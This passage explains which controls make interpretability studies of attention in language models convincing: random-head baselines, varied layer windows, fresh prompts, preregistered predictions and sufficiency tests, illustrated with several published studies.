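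Salazar and colleagues' conflict test also covers every layer, but it is informative for a different reason. The two prompts contain the same question and differ only in the image, so the vectors at the question words differ only because of information from the image. The last position can still attend to the original image tokens, so the model could have followed either source.

Khan and colleagues ran similar checks on their code before drawing conclusions. Replacing a layer's values with its own values changed nothing, as it should have, and their rewritten attention function gave almost the same scores as the original.

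### Controls for a convincing study

The most basic control is to block a similar set of edges that shouldn't matter. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, accuracy changed by less than one point when the blocked text was a random stretch of the same length as the real target. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* includes a more thorough control. It studies two or three heads per model that link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the identity it belongs to. In four instruction-tuned models, blocking these heads' edges between the item and the identity weakened the link by 12 to 24%. For comparison, the researchers blocked the same edges in 100 random sets of heads per model, with the same number of heads from the same layers. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

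In the study's other control, blocking the same heads' edges from an unrelated identity did change the link, but strengthened it by 5 to 6%. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the weakening.

A random control can also overturn a finding. Gao and Gao identified six heads that seemed to write a sentence's class into its label word, but removing them had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers. This step seems to depend on a larger group of heads, so presenting those six as the mechanism would have been misleading.

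A knockout result can also depend on which layers the window covers. Zhou and colleagues found that masking attention around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B sharply lowered accuracy on prompts with "not", while masking around layer 17 raised it. A single window covering both regions could have shown almost no effect, because the two changes could cancel out. Trying several window widths and positions guards against this, and against results that appear at only one setting.

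Researchers who search through many heads and layers will find some that look important by chance, so they should test their choice on fresh prompts. Khan and colleagues chose which layers to block in Laya using two kinds of question, then tested the block on two others. On the two new kinds, the model followed a misplaced name 19.4% of the time with the block, down from 75.0% without it. Across all four kinds, accuracy with the names in their proper places barely fell, from 90.3% to 90.0%, so the block hadn't simply broken the model.

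They also wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Nine of the 12 they could score failed. For example, they expected Laya to read the names in the first third of its layers, but it read them in the middle. After seeing the results, they could easily have explained the middle layers as the natural place.

Fresh prompts should differ in form as well as content. Mamidanna and colleagues found a reduced version of Llama-3-8B with only two layers of reading. It still correctly answered every prompt of the form "The sum of 42 and 20 is" that the full model got right. When they put the same additions into a short story about cookies, the full model solved 99.8% of them, but the reduced version kept only 0.5% of those right answers.

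Finally, a study should test whether the proposed route is sufficient by keeping it and disabling the rest. Mamidanna and colleagues ran both this test and knockouts, and the results mostly agreed. Their two reading layers are 15 and 16, counting from zero. In the full model, blocking the last position from reading other tokens in layer 15 alone caused a large drop on every task, and blocking it in layer 16 harmed all but two tasks.

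Blocking layer 13 in the full model harmed calculations such as 90 − 20 − 15, so the knockout alone would have made that layer look like an essential part of the route. Yet the reduced model reaches 99.5% of the full model's accuracy on these calculations without passing any information about particular numbers between tokens in layer 13. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Masking the layer may produce a vector that later layers handle badly, while the reduced model supplies a suitable average.
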